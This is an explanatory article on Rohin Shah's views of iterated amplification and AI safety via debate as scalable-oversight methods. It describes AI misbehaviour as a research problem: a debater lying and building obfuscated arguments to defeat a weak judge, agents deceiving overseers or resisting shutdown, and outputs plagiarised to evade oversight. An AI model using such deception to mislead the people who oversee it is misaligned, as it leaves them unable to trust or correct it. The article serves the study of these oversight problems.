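# Rohin Shah on iterated amplification and AI safety via debate

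## How iterated amplification and debate are meant to work

Iterated amplification and debate are two methods for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot check unaided. Paul Christiano devised iterated amplification while at OpenAI, and in 2018 he, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei proposed debate. Rohin Shah has written about both since that year, when he started the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research on making AI systems do what people want. He was a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, from 2014 to 2020, according to the profile *Rohin Shah* from the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). He later joined Google DeepMind, where he heads work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work.

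Training a machine learning system requires a signal, some way to tell a good output from a bad one, and both methods are meant for tasks where that signal is hard to get. A program can score a game of Go, a person can label photographs, and someone who could never program a robot to do a backflip can still say which attempt looked better. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) considered tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network, that one person can neither do nor judge. Waiting to see how a policy turns out takes years. A substitute such as user satisfaction gives an immediate signal, but a system that maximises it hard enough may learn to manipulate its users into giving high ratings. In an interview that Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025, Shah said the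 difficulty of overseeing superhuman models was part of what first made him worry about misaligned AI.

### One round of amplification, and the next

Christiano's remedy is to give the person help from the very model that is in training. Call the person H and the model X. One round runs like this:

1. H receives a question Q and, instead of answering it, writes a subquestion whose answer would help.
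2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H reads the answer and writes another subquestion, and this repeats a fixed number of times.
3. H combines the subanswers into an answer A.
4. The trainers collect many such pairs of Q and A, and train X to produce A directly from Q.

The teamwork between H and the copies is called amplification. The training at the end, called distillation, yields a fast model that reproduces in one step roughly what the slow team worked out.

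At the start X answers at random, so H ignores it and X learns only what a person can answer alone. In the next round H can hand those simple questions to X and so answer questions one layer harder, which X then learns to answer too. H working with X stays a little ahead of X alone, and X keeps learning to match it. Christiano and colleagues wrote that, if all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H.

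Ajeya Cotra's explainer *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* compares iterated amplification to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network guesses a good move, a slow search that runs the network many times finds a better one, and the network trains on the search's choice. An important difference is that the rules of Go determine who won, whereas amplification has no outside score. What counts as a good answer depends entirely on how H picks subquestions and weighs the replies, including H's value judgments.

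X can learn from the team in different ways. In the version above, X copies the team's answers, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls "imitative amplification". Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward from the team and training X to maximise it.

In their own experiments, a hand-written program replaced the human, H, on five puzzles. In one, the model was given a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to predict where an item would land after up to 64 repeats of the shuffle. The program split a question about 32 repeats into two subquestions: where do 16 repeats take the item, and where do 16 more take it from there? On all five puzzles, the model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and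 24,000 calls to the splitting program, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked examples. So the loop can be stable without an answer key, at least when somebody already knows how to split the problem. The experiments did not test whether people can split the problems they care about.

### Factored cognition and corrigibility

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can do any task by splitting it into small questions, which others answer separately with little time and context. Ought, a non-profit that studied the idea, describes the pieces in *Factored Cognition* as "many small and mostly independent tasks".

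Christiano and colleagues argued that amplification requires less of its teams than an employer requires of a human team. The copies of X may work one after another, and they have no office politics. They also need not be efficient, since the team's answers are worth learning from even if ten copies do only 10% better than one. The underlying assumption is still ambitious. In Cotra's version, some people are above a threshold of general ability, past which they could eventually solve anything an arbitrarily intelligent system could, given unlimited time, memory and similarly able assistants. Insight is hard to reconcile with this assumption, because someone who sees the solution to a problem after weeks of thought often cannot say what led to it, and so has no subquestions to hand out.

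A capable team could also pursue the wrong goals. Cotra's further conditions are that neither amplification nor distillation introduces goals of the model's own. Christiano most wanted to preserve corrigibility through the rounds. A corrigible AI keeps people in control by not deceiving them, asking when unsure and accepting being shut down. An early model cannot know everything its users value, but it might learn to be corrigible, and more capable later versions could then find out what the users want. Christiano also thought corrigibility was a broad target, because a sufficiently corrigible system would tend to become more corrigible as people corrected it.

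Nobody has settled how to build such a system. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 conference paper, starts from the observation that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist changes, since an AI will struggle to achieve its goal after people shut it down. The paper proposes rewriting the goal so that the AI gains nothing by resisting an update. This method worked in small grid worlds and in language models that received it through their prompts.

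### From question to verdict

Debate came out of an attempt to understand amplification better. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the game as follows:

1. Two debaters, normally copies of one model, see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "choose whoever said the most useful true thing".
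5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training pushes both debaters towards winning.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the user's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A debater who switches to another answer partway through, such as Hawaii, concedes the debate. The exchange stops when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, so the debaters do not list every merit of every destination.

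Debate is meant to be used for training. Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, explained in an April 2021 episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP that a single transcript is weak evidence, because the losing side may have missed the best objection. The idea is that a model trained for long enough to win debates will learn to give correct answers, which users can then accept without going through the debate. A person doesn't have to judge every training debate, since a second model can learn to predict the human verdicts.

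Debate relies on the hope that exposing a lie is easier than telling one. A false claim has to fit with everything else the judge can check, and the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. If that holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and both debaters should move towards it during training. Irving and colleagues called this an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. They worried in particular about judges who believe what they want to hear, and about arguments that depend on concepts no judge understands. They also admitted that training an AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. But they thought rewarding both debaters for honesty would be no safer, because nobody can define honesty for the machine in advance, so the pair could agree on a consistent set of lies.

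### What a weak judge could settle

The formal case for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts questions by the resources a computer needs to answer them. In this analysis, the human judge is replaced by a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The problem is then to determine how hard a question this program can settle with help from debaters of unlimited ability.

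If one AI presents an answer with its evidence and the judge checks it directly, they can answer questions in the class NP. These are questions where a "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check, however long it takes to find. For example, a very large sudoku may take a long time to solve, but a filled-in grid is quick to check.

Now let a second AI reply. Alice wins on a question $q$ if

$$\exists a\;\forall b\;\; J(q,a,b)=1,$$

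that is, if she has some statement $a$ such that, whatever Bob's reply $b$, the judge $J$ rules for her. Each further exchange adds another "there is a statement such that, for every reply". When the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game reaches the class PSPACE: every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. PSPACE contains all of NP and, most researchers believe, a great deal more. One member is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of moves. There is no obvious short proof of that, because a proof would have to cover every possible reply. Two perfect players can settle it by playing a single game, and a novice can count the score.

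Counting primes shows how debate works. There are 82,025 primes below 2<sup>20</sup>, which is about a million. Suppose Alice says there are 82,026. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and since her two figures have to add up to 82,026, at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after 20 halvings they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check Alice's addition and test whether that number is prime. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no wrong count to pick.

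Irving and colleagues offered the theorem as an analogy, to illustrate that the judge need not limit the system. The theorem does not show that people judge as reliably as an algorithm, and it assumes that both debaters play optimally, an assumption that later caused serious problems for debate.

### One question, 81 leaves

Christiano and colleagues worked through the question of which of two designs for a city's public transit is better. Suppose this question splits into three subquestions (usefulness, total cost and risks), each of those splits into three more, and so on for four levels. The bottom level then has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 small questions, the leaves of the tree. Somebody has to answer each of the 40 questions above them by combining three subanswers.

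With amplification, the model first learns to answer leaf questions as a person would. A person who can call that model three times can then answer each of the 27 questions one level up, and the model learns to answer those too. Three more rounds cover the level with 9 questions, the level with 3, and the original question at the top. After five rounds the model answers the original question directly. If nothing has gone wrong, its answer approximates what 121 people would have produced together, with one person on each question in the tree. No one has to assemble the whole tree, because each training example covers only one question and its immediate subquestions. The finished model may reach its answers in a very different way.

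In a debate, Alice answers the top question and its three subquestions, and Bob picks the subanswer he thinks is false. Suppose he picks total cost. Alice breaks that down, and they repeat the process as Bob picks maintenance, then track repair, then what a comparable city spends on track repair. This fourth choice is a leaf, a figure the judge can look up. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) likewise describes debate as zooming in on a claim that is easy to verify.

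The judge has checked only one of 81 leaves, which would be poor evidence if the path were random. If Alice's tree had a single false leaf, a random path would miss it 80 times out of 81, but Bob finds it every time if he knows where it is. Doubling the depth to eight levels would give 6,561 leaves, but Bob would need only eight choices to reach one. The judge can check so few leaves only because Bob is skilled at finding false ones, so the judge could miss an error that Bob doesn't find.

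Amplification relies on the person to think of the right subquestions, while debate uses an AI that has an incentive to find flaws. But in debate Alice is defending her answer throughout, whereas the copies that answer subquestions in amplification have no stake in the final answer. Irving and colleagues thought the two methods were similar enough to combine, for instance by training amplification's questioner to expose the answerer's mistakes.

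Debate is also easier to test with people, as Barnes pointed out, because it takes only two debaters and a judge. Acting out a tree of 30 questions takes 30 participants, because none of them may see the others' context.

### The 2018 test with handwritten digits

The only formal experiment in the 2018 debate paper used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole image, but the judge saw only the pixels they revealed, one per turn. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and each had to name its digit at the start. The judge picked the right digit 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, the honest debater's six-pixel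 win rate fell to 74.4%.

This test provides little evidence about human judges. OpenAI pointed out in *AI safety via debate* (2018), its post announcing the work, that the judge was an image classifier. The classifier had no prior opinions to flatter and no language to misread, and the debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not invent them. The debaters were search programs with full access to the judge, so the test also did not show whether training would produce debaters this good. The only test with people was an informal game at OpenAI in which two players argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and the honest player tended to win.

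## Shah's case for the two methods and his early doubts, 2018 to 2020

Shah at first struggled to see how a debate picks out one path through a tree of arguments. He said so in May 2018, soon after OpenAI announced the method, when he summarised a write-up by Vaniver, a blogger who had played several rounds of the debate game that OpenAI released. Vaniver came away more optimistic about debate, but worried that it worked in these games only because they were toy examples. Shah commented that concrete examples like Vaniver's would have helped him understand the method.

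Shah's own research was then on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), working out what people want by watching what they do. People make systematic mistakes, and an algorithm that ignores this may conclude that graduate students like missing deadlines. In the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), a podcast interview with Lucas Perry, he explained why behaviour alone cannot reveal which choices are mistakes. If Shah picks an apple over an orange, he may like apples and choose well, or he may like oranges and be so bad at choosing that he always takes the wrong fruit. An algorithm needs some further assumption to tell which is true.

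He also doubted that values inferred from life today would make sense in a very different future. For example, if people could copy themselves as software, someone could make millions of copies and decide every election under the rule of one vote per person. Shah said he was fairly confident that nobody should use IRL to infer a utility function (a score for how good each outcome is) and then have an AI maximise it over the long term.

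Shah sorted the alternatives into two camps. One would build AI systems that interact with people, learn their current preferences and norms, and keep up as these change. The other, which includes amplification and debate, would have an AI do much more of the explicit reasoning that people already do. "I am optimistic about both of them," he said, and he wanted people to research both. He had been in the field for about 15 months, and said he didn't have much more of a perspective than that.

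### What more thinking could buy

The main attraction of amplification and debate was that they aim to exceed human ability. In a 2020 talk surveying the field, Shah used AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol to explain why this is hard for methods that learn from people. AlphaGo's 37th move looked crazy to people but turned out to be crucial. AlphaGo could find it because it was trained on whether it won, so nobody had to recognise the move as good. An AI that learns from human demonstrations gets no information about how to beat the demonstrator, and one that learns from human evaluations cannot learn to prefer good actions that the evaluators would reject.

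Shah suggested avoiding this problem by improving the supervision. An AI that could approximate in a few minutes the decision a person would reach after 1,000 years of thought would presumably be superintelligent. Amplification and debate are attempts to train such an AI without needing a person to think for that long.

Shah had already given his opinion on part of this in January 2019, in the newsletter issue *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*. He felt "pretty optimistic" that a person thinking for a long time could become superhuman by current standards. Whether a person could do so in the structured way that amplification requires was a separate question, which Christiano had framed in terms of obstructions. An obstruction divides all possible ways of behaving into a weaker group and a stronger group, such that amplifying a member of the weaker group never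 produces anything as good as any member of the stronger one. Extra rounds of amplification will not get past an obstruction.

Another advantage Shah saw in amplification and debate was that they have a clear ground truth to aim for, namely what a person would conclude after a very long time to think. In an April 2020 conversation with Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on the amplification paper, he contrasted them with ambitious value learning, which tries to find a utility function good enough to guide a superintelligent AI but has no such ground truth.

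This target also adapts to new circumstances. Shah had told the Future of Life Institute that a person deliberating in a world where voters could be copied would ask what moral intuitions lay behind giving everyone an equal vote, and whether some other rule would respect them. An AI that approximated this deliberation would do the same, but it would also inherit people's failings. Shah worried that most people never do moral philosophy, and that moral progress might come only from new generations with different views. He hoped that training the people who supply the data would help.

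### A class of algorithms

Early in 2020 Shah published his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, which links to more than 300 articles. It's a weaker guide to his opinions than the newsletter, where he labelled them. In the review, he explained by default what other researchers had said, in terms they would accept, and put his own opinions in italics. Sentences with "I think" or "it seems to me" are clearly his. In much of the material on amplification and debate, he is reporting the views of others in the field.

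He described iterated amplification there as a broad class of algorithms. Any step that gains capability but loses efficiency can serve as amplification, and any step that does the reverse can serve as distillation. The hope is to analyse the safety of the whole class at once instead of each training method separately. One member of the class is recursive reward modelling, in which people train AI helpers to evaluate simple tasks and then use them to evaluate harder ones. To train an AI to write fantasy novels, for example, they might first train helpers to summarise plots and comment on character development, because reading every draft in full would take too long.

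Repeating a method can weaken its safety guarantee, as a technique called quantilisation shows. A quantiliser picks at random from the top 1/*Q* of the actions that some base system might take, which multiplies the risk of failure by at most *Q*. If the base system fails at most 1% of the time and *Q* is 5, the upper limit on the failure rate is 5% after one round, 25% after two and a meaningless 125% after three.

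Amplification therefore needs every round to preserve safety. In the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*, from April 2019, Shah illustrated the rounds with made-up capability scores. Distilling a person at level 5 might give a fast model at level 4, amplifying that model might give a slow team at level 8, and distilling the team might give a fast model at level 7. When Perry asked why the model should stay aligned through distillation, Shah replied, "That's an open problem." The hope was that because the team is smarter than the model it trains, it could design a reward the model can't easily game.

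### Knowing everything the agent knows

Shah had already discussed a problem with that hope in January 2019, when he summarised Christiano's post on reward engineering. An overseer can be smarter than an agent and still not know how the agent produced its output. For example, an agent asked to draw original artwork might copy an existing picture with slight changes, and an overseer who sees only the finished drawing may not notice. In his opinion on the post, in *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*, Shah called this information asymmetry "a major issue". He considered it the strongest argument that any solution to alignment must include transparency, some way to see how a model reaches its outputs.

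He also thought there was a strong argument against having the agent imitate its overseer. The agent may be unable to do what a smarter overseer does, and trying to copy it could put the agent in situations its training never covered. This argument counts against versions of distillation in which the model copies the team. Shah thought the most likely way forward was for the overseer to reward the agent's actions directly, with other techniques to reduce the number of actions it has to judge.

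Universality would close the gap because it means the overseer knows everything the agent knows, including how the agent chose its output. In his talk, Shah used the example of an agent that must write a new novel with access to a library. It might lift passages from five books and join them into something that reads well. To catch this from the text alone, the overseer would have to search thousands of books. But the agent knows which five it used, so an overseer with universality would know too, and could penalise the plagiarism.

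For amplification, the overseer is the tree of people answering one another's subquestions, and the hope is that this tree knows any fact that a sufficiently smaller computation knows. The *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* says universality would allow a much stronger conceptual argument for safety, but it has to hold throughout training, not only for the finished model. Universality is a more demanding condition than getting answers right, because a tree could give an excellent opinion of the novel without knowing where the sentences came from.

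Debate has a similar requirement. Shah told the Future of Life Institute in 2019 that exposing a lie would be easier than telling one only if the second debater had all the information the first was using. Using two copies of the same model is a natural way to arrange that, though he did not discuss whether copies would always be enough.

### Searching for incorrigible behaviour

Ordinary training makes a system behave well on average, which is not enough if one lapse could be a disaster. To address this, Christiano proposed adversarial training, in which an adversary, an AI or a team of people and AIs, searches for inputs on which the agent deceives people or resists their control, and the developers train that behaviour away. Amplification could supply the adversary, because the amplified team is meant to be aligned and more capable than the agent it is checking.

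Giving his own view in the *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, Shah wrote that solving this one problem would bring "a lot of the value" of the whole amplification agenda. If developers could take any agent and very probably find the inputs on which it is incorrigible, they would presumably not deploy an agent that had such inputs. Amplification would still add some safety, because without it the adversary would be only about as capable as the agent and would not automatically be aligned. Shah thought that solving the problem without amplification would probably not give a worst-case guarantee but might be good enough.

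If he was right, a developer might get much of the safety without training its main system by amplification. But his argument assumes a method that finds the bad inputs with high probability, and finding them may be most of the difficulty when the agent is as clever as the adversary. It also assumes that developers will hold back a valuable system that fails the test. Even a corrigible agent that is honest and easy to shut down could recommend the wrong transit system, so people would still need a way to train it on questions they cannot judge.

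Some critics argued that adversarial training could never work because machine learning would not pick up the intended meaning of corrigibility. Shah didn't think this objection was critical. As he understood it, the critics expected the learned concept to break down in some situations, and the entire point of the adversary is to find those situations. His reply therefore depends on how well the adversary can find them.

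### The dispute over factored cognition

All of this assumes that a tree of people with little time each can do the work. In 2019 Shah gave the Future of Life Institute an example that he thought would be extremely hard: people who know no differential geometry get ten minutes each to solve the last problem in a textbook on the subject. None of them has time to read the book. If splitting the problem up does not help, amplification that starts from people with ten minutes each will fail on it too.

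He also had unexplained insights in his own work. When he got a hard programming question, he often sensed which technique would work before he could explain why, and he put this down to years of practice. The agent would need to have such an intuition from the start, or the tree would have to rediscover it through explicit steps.

In the April 2020 conversation, Shah said he had first thought factored cognition was never going to work. He became more hopeful for two reasons. First, people can split a question at a higher level than the obvious one. Someone asked how to run a company can start by asking what a chief executive should think about, or how best to approach the question, instead of starting with hiring and accounts. Second, the tree of questions can be enormous, equivalent to thousands of years of human effort, which leaves room for this kind of planning. He concluded, "seems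 possible. I don't really know."

Shlegeris estimated a 30% to 50% chance that factored cognition would basically work out. Shah called that perfectly reasonable and said he could imagine thinking about it for a day and arriving at any number between 20% and 80%.

Shah thought the hard cases were people like the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who would see at once that an answer was a continued fraction and then which one. Shah suggested that a large enough tree could try many possibilities, discover intuitions that work, and rely on them because they work. Shlegeris objected that the tree can't depend on brute-force search, because a trained model can compress a huge human process only if the process was huge because people are inefficient, not because the problem needs that much computation. Shah agreed about the search but pointed out that if somebody can solve a problem by a flash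 of intuition, an efficient method must exist. It was an open question whether distillation would find that method.

The *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* also notes that people in the tree could in principle carry out the steps of any computer program without understanding it, and so solve whatever the program solves. That would remove the guarantee of alignment, because nobody would be applying human judgment to the problem. Even if people reason normally, the tree may not be safe just because each person in it is, and a clever enough argument might mislead some of them. One response is to give each person only very small questions, on which such failures are less likely, but this makes factored cognition harder because problems have to be split into even smaller pieces.

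Shah reported that amplification and debate would probably either both work or both fail, since they approximate the answer of the same kind of tree. Theorists had proved that sufficiently long debates find the truth in a simplified model where the debaters can reveal all their information, but this result does not carry over well to real debates. It was also unclear how debate would handle ambiguous questions, even if lies are easy to detect. After 2020, Shah also considered the problem of arguments too tangled for either debater to find the false step.

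### Whether the structure can compete

A safe training method will do little good if developers can get much more capable systems without it. In the *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, Shah recorded the objection that iterated amplification imposes a particular structure on algorithms, while the best machine learning methods may need a different structure or different training environments. He also recorded the reply that developers could train a question-answering system by amplification alongside the more capable system, plausibly without much extra expense.

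The reply addresses the cost of training but not the problem of oversight. To supervise the other system, the question-answerer needs the knowledge that system has, but the two would have learned in different ways. So this arrangement depends on universality at least as much as the original one did. If the question-answerer only advises people, it does nothing to make the other system safe.

The objection also has a more theoretical version. Amplification trains a model over many rounds, which may take few extra resources if every powerful AI needs a similar process. But if machine learning could directly find the best solution to any objective, amplification would take far more resources than the unsafe alternative.

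One of Shah's own forecasts strengthens the objection, although he did not connect the two. Commenting in January 2019 on an experiment with self-driving cars, he predicted that the first powerful AI systems would be modular, with separate parts for separate jobs, and that systems trained as a single whole would overtake them as data and computing power grew. Amplification doesn't require the final model to be modular, but it does require training on questions that people can divide into smaller ones. Training a system as a single whole doesn't have that restriction.

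### How highly he rated the methods

Shah never ranked amplification or debate first in these years. In the 2019 interview, he described the aim of building an AI that is trying to help people as "probably the thing that I'm most excited about". Amplification came up afterwards as one of the algorithms meant to achieve that aim. In 2020 he agreed with Shlegeris that research on factored cognition was "one of the higher value things" to work on, but added that he might be more excited about universality. He also warned readers of his review that the order of its topics was not a ranking.

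Shah was more hopeful about the two methods than about ambitious value learning. In April 2020 he said that nobody had really proposed how to do ambitious value learning, with the possible exception of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which he thought gave little detail. He remained interested in more modest kinds of value learning, where an AI learns what people want now and keeps checking with them. But in his 2020 talk, he said that one formal version, in which an AI helps a person whose goals it has to infer, required an exceptional amount of computation and a good model of how people's behaviour relates to their preferences.

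Shah's optimism about alignment as a whole came mostly from sources other than these two methods. He told the Future of Life Institute in 2019 that promising technical approaches contributed to it, but that he relied more on convincing people the problem was important and getting developers to coordinate on safety. He also gave less weight than many colleagues to AI systems that maximise a single goal over the long term. He said he was more optimistic than those colleagues but probably more pessimistic than the average person.

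## Obfuscated arguments and the attempts to fix debate

Debate works only if the honest side can find the false step in a dishonest argument. Barnes and Christiano tested whether people can do this in debates on physics problems, including ones about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They wanted judges who could follow an argument but not solve the problem alone, so they chose people who passed a short critical reasoning test and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

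*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that dishonest debaters had found several ways to win, and that rule changes could deal with all but one. For example, a debater might use a vague term early on and decide later what it meant. Cross-examination addresses this by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement, which doesn't know how the debate went afterward. They had no fix for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false answer in which neither debater can find the wrong step.

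### How to hide an error from yourself

To build such an argument, the dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would use. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both points in the same way, without ever having to know where the error is.

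Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F in formal logic. She picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and argues both that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. If she defends each claim in the same way with a new 50–50 statement, she has four claims, one of which is false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and each has less than a 1% chance of being the false one.

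If one step in a 100-step argument is wrong and nobody knows which, a judge who checks one step at random has a 1% chance of finding the error. For a 95% chance, the judge has to check 95 different steps, which is nearly the whole argument. In the transit debate, Bob could reach the false leaf in four choices only because he knew where it was.

The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong, but can say only that some step must be false and that each step has a small chance of being the false one. A dishonest debater can make the same objection to a sound argument. Honest arguments in the physics debates were also long, and a few errors could ruin them. One had around 30 questions with less than half of its tree filled in. The debaters' probabilities at the end points differed by at most four percentage points, so the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with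 the honest debater. A judge who checks individual steps will find that all of them are correct in a sound argument and almost all are correct in an obfuscated one.

### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the symmetry with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes and that nobody could factor. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says yes, because a standard test shows the number is not prime, and offers a two-step proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says no, picks a number X such that a factor seems as likely to lie below X as above it, and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it.

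At least one of those claims is false, but if an honest debater could always tell which one, they could factor RSA-2048. So the honest debater can say only that one of the two must be wrong, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the two steps of the proof. In the prime-counting debate, Bob could tell which claim was false because he could count the primes himself.

Barnes and Christiano did not believe this example would defeat debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might persuade the judge that an error in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. A failed search for errors would then support the proof but do little for the dishonest argument. They thought the physics arguments were harder to tell apart. This has had little testing. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in those arguments, the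 reply was "Not systematically".

### From PSPACE to MA

The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited ability. Barnes and Christiano never expected real debaters to have this, but they hoped that a trained model's concepts would guide it through an argument far too long to write out. An obfuscated argument defeats this hope because the dishonest debater can choose a line of argument where those concepts don't help.

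Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA (Merlin–Arthur). In MA, as in NP, someone supplies a written proof and a fast checker accepts or rejects it, but the MA checker may flip coins and has a small chance of error. Debaters could still write out their arguments in full and search each other's for contradictions. This would be useful because an argument can be too long for a person to read but short enough for a model to write. But debaters could no longer rely on the exponentially large argument trees that made debate so attractive.

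A lot of expert knowledge would be out of reach too. Barnes and Christiano thought experts can be justified in being 90% confident of a claim far more often than they can write an argument for it that a layperson can check step by step. Shah's hunches about programming are knowledge of this kind.

Amplification has no dishonest opponent, but a person can still split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer. In the transit example, H might ask for a maintenance figure that the model can only guess, and the error would pass up the tree into the final answer. A reply under Barnes and Christiano's post pointed out that people cannot always tell such a tree from a good one without unpacking all of it.

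### Shah's response

Shah covered the finding in the Alignment Newsletter on 6 January 2021. He called it a challenging problem that also affects amplification. He felt that it could matter in practice, but also that researchers should be able to address it with whatever techniques they use for robustness, which keep a model's behaviour good on unfamiliar or hostile inputs. He was "very confused" about this and wanted to see more work on it.

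A reader asked for more detail on the robustness techniques, and Shah did not answer in the thread. One candidate is adversarial training, in which the judge and the honest debater learn to resist obfuscated arguments. But this training requires someone to know when an argument has fooled the judge. Developers can tell when they already know the answer to the question, but debate is meant for questions they can't answer. They would have to hope that a suspicion of bad arguments learned on questions with known answers carries over to the others, and debate itself gives no reason to expect that.

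Requiring arguments to be robust is more promising. Barnes and Christiano had observed that random checks are enough if an argument fails only when it contains many flaws. Theorists later built two debate protocols around this idea.

### Writing out the whole argument

An earlier fix, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), changed what the debaters have to do but not the arguments themselves. In its protocols, an honest debater can always win using a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many.

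The drawback is that the debaters must write out the full argument in steps that people can judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. The debater who wrote the code would have to document how and why every part of it works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

An argument that a human can judge may be far too long to write out. If a question splits into three at each of 30 levels, its tree has about 206 trillion leaves, although a model may have learned a shortcut to the answer. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (August 2024), Shah, Farquhar and Dragan acknowledged that the honest strategy was efficient only relative to the length of the human-judgeable argument. They wanted it to be efficient relative to the length of an argument that an AI could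 judge, and their team had work in progress that they hoped would close the gap.

### The perpetual-motion box

In the comments on that summary, a reader called bhauth argued that debate fails when the judge lacks the necessary concepts. Suppose an inventor shows your boss a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. You say that perpetual motion is impossible, but your boss has never heard of the idea. The inventor plugs in an appliance, it runs, and your boss is convinced.

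Shah suggested several responses. You could argue that the demonstration only shows that the box makes some electricity. You could break your claim down until it rests on an experiment the boss can perform, though he noted that this would probably run into obfuscated arguments. You could also cross-examine the inventor, who might agree in another context that such machines are impossible. Since the debaters are supposed to be copies of one AI with the same information, you should also know how the trick works and be able to explain it. Shah conceded that this last response fails if both debaters know from theory that the box is impossible but neither knows what is wrong with this one.

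bhauth doubted that anyone could reduce the claim to a practical number of experiments without ideas such as entropy, which the boss doesn't understand. Shah answered that the boss doesn't need to understand the whole argument. It might consist of three claims: energy is conserved, electricity is a form of energy, and the box has no infinite source of energy. The inventor has to dispute at least one of them, and the debate continues on that one alone. If it is conservation of energy, the next round might be about how often people have tested the principle and with what results.

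Shah and bhauth disagreed most about how large the gap between the judge and the debaters would be. bhauth thought people already fail to grasp one another's concepts all the time. Shah did not expect a gap too large to bridge with enough time and explanation, and he wanted to keep it small by aligning AI systems in stages. Another commenter agreed with bhauth that large gaps were dangerous and proposed creating smaller ones by adding noise to a strong model to weaken it gradually.

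Shah's replies deal fairly well with a judge who is ignorant but patient, but not with obfuscation. He conceded the case where both debaters know that a conclusion is false but cannot find the local error, which is the same case Barnes and Christiano had described.

### Asking for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate no longer requires the honest side to find the error. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, set out the protocol as follows:

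1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and they repeat the process until the judge can decide the claim directly.

In each round the judge also checks whether Bob's new probabilities fit the one he gave to the larger claim. Alice gains points if they are off in the direction she predicted and loses points if she was wrong. The stakes multiply each round. If they grow tenfold, the third round is worth 1,000 points and the first two 110 together. So if Bob starts with a lie and later has to return to the truth, an honest Alice comes out ahead however late he does so.

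Now suppose Alice offers 100 steps, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each step a 99% chance of being true and the conclusion almost no chance. These estimates are consistent, because one false step is enough to ruin the conclusion. To win, Alice has to show that one of the 99% figures is unreasonable, but she can't, because she doesn't know where the error is either. Bob needs only slightly more computing power than she does.

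But a dishonest Bob can do the same to a sound argument of 100 steps. His figure for each step is off by only one percentage point, which is too little for Alice to exploit, but together the errors let him reject a true conclusion. An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. If a claim rests on three independent pieces of evidence, each 90% likely to hold up, it is 73% likely when it needs all three and 97% likely when any two are enough. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence, but left open how often there is enough.

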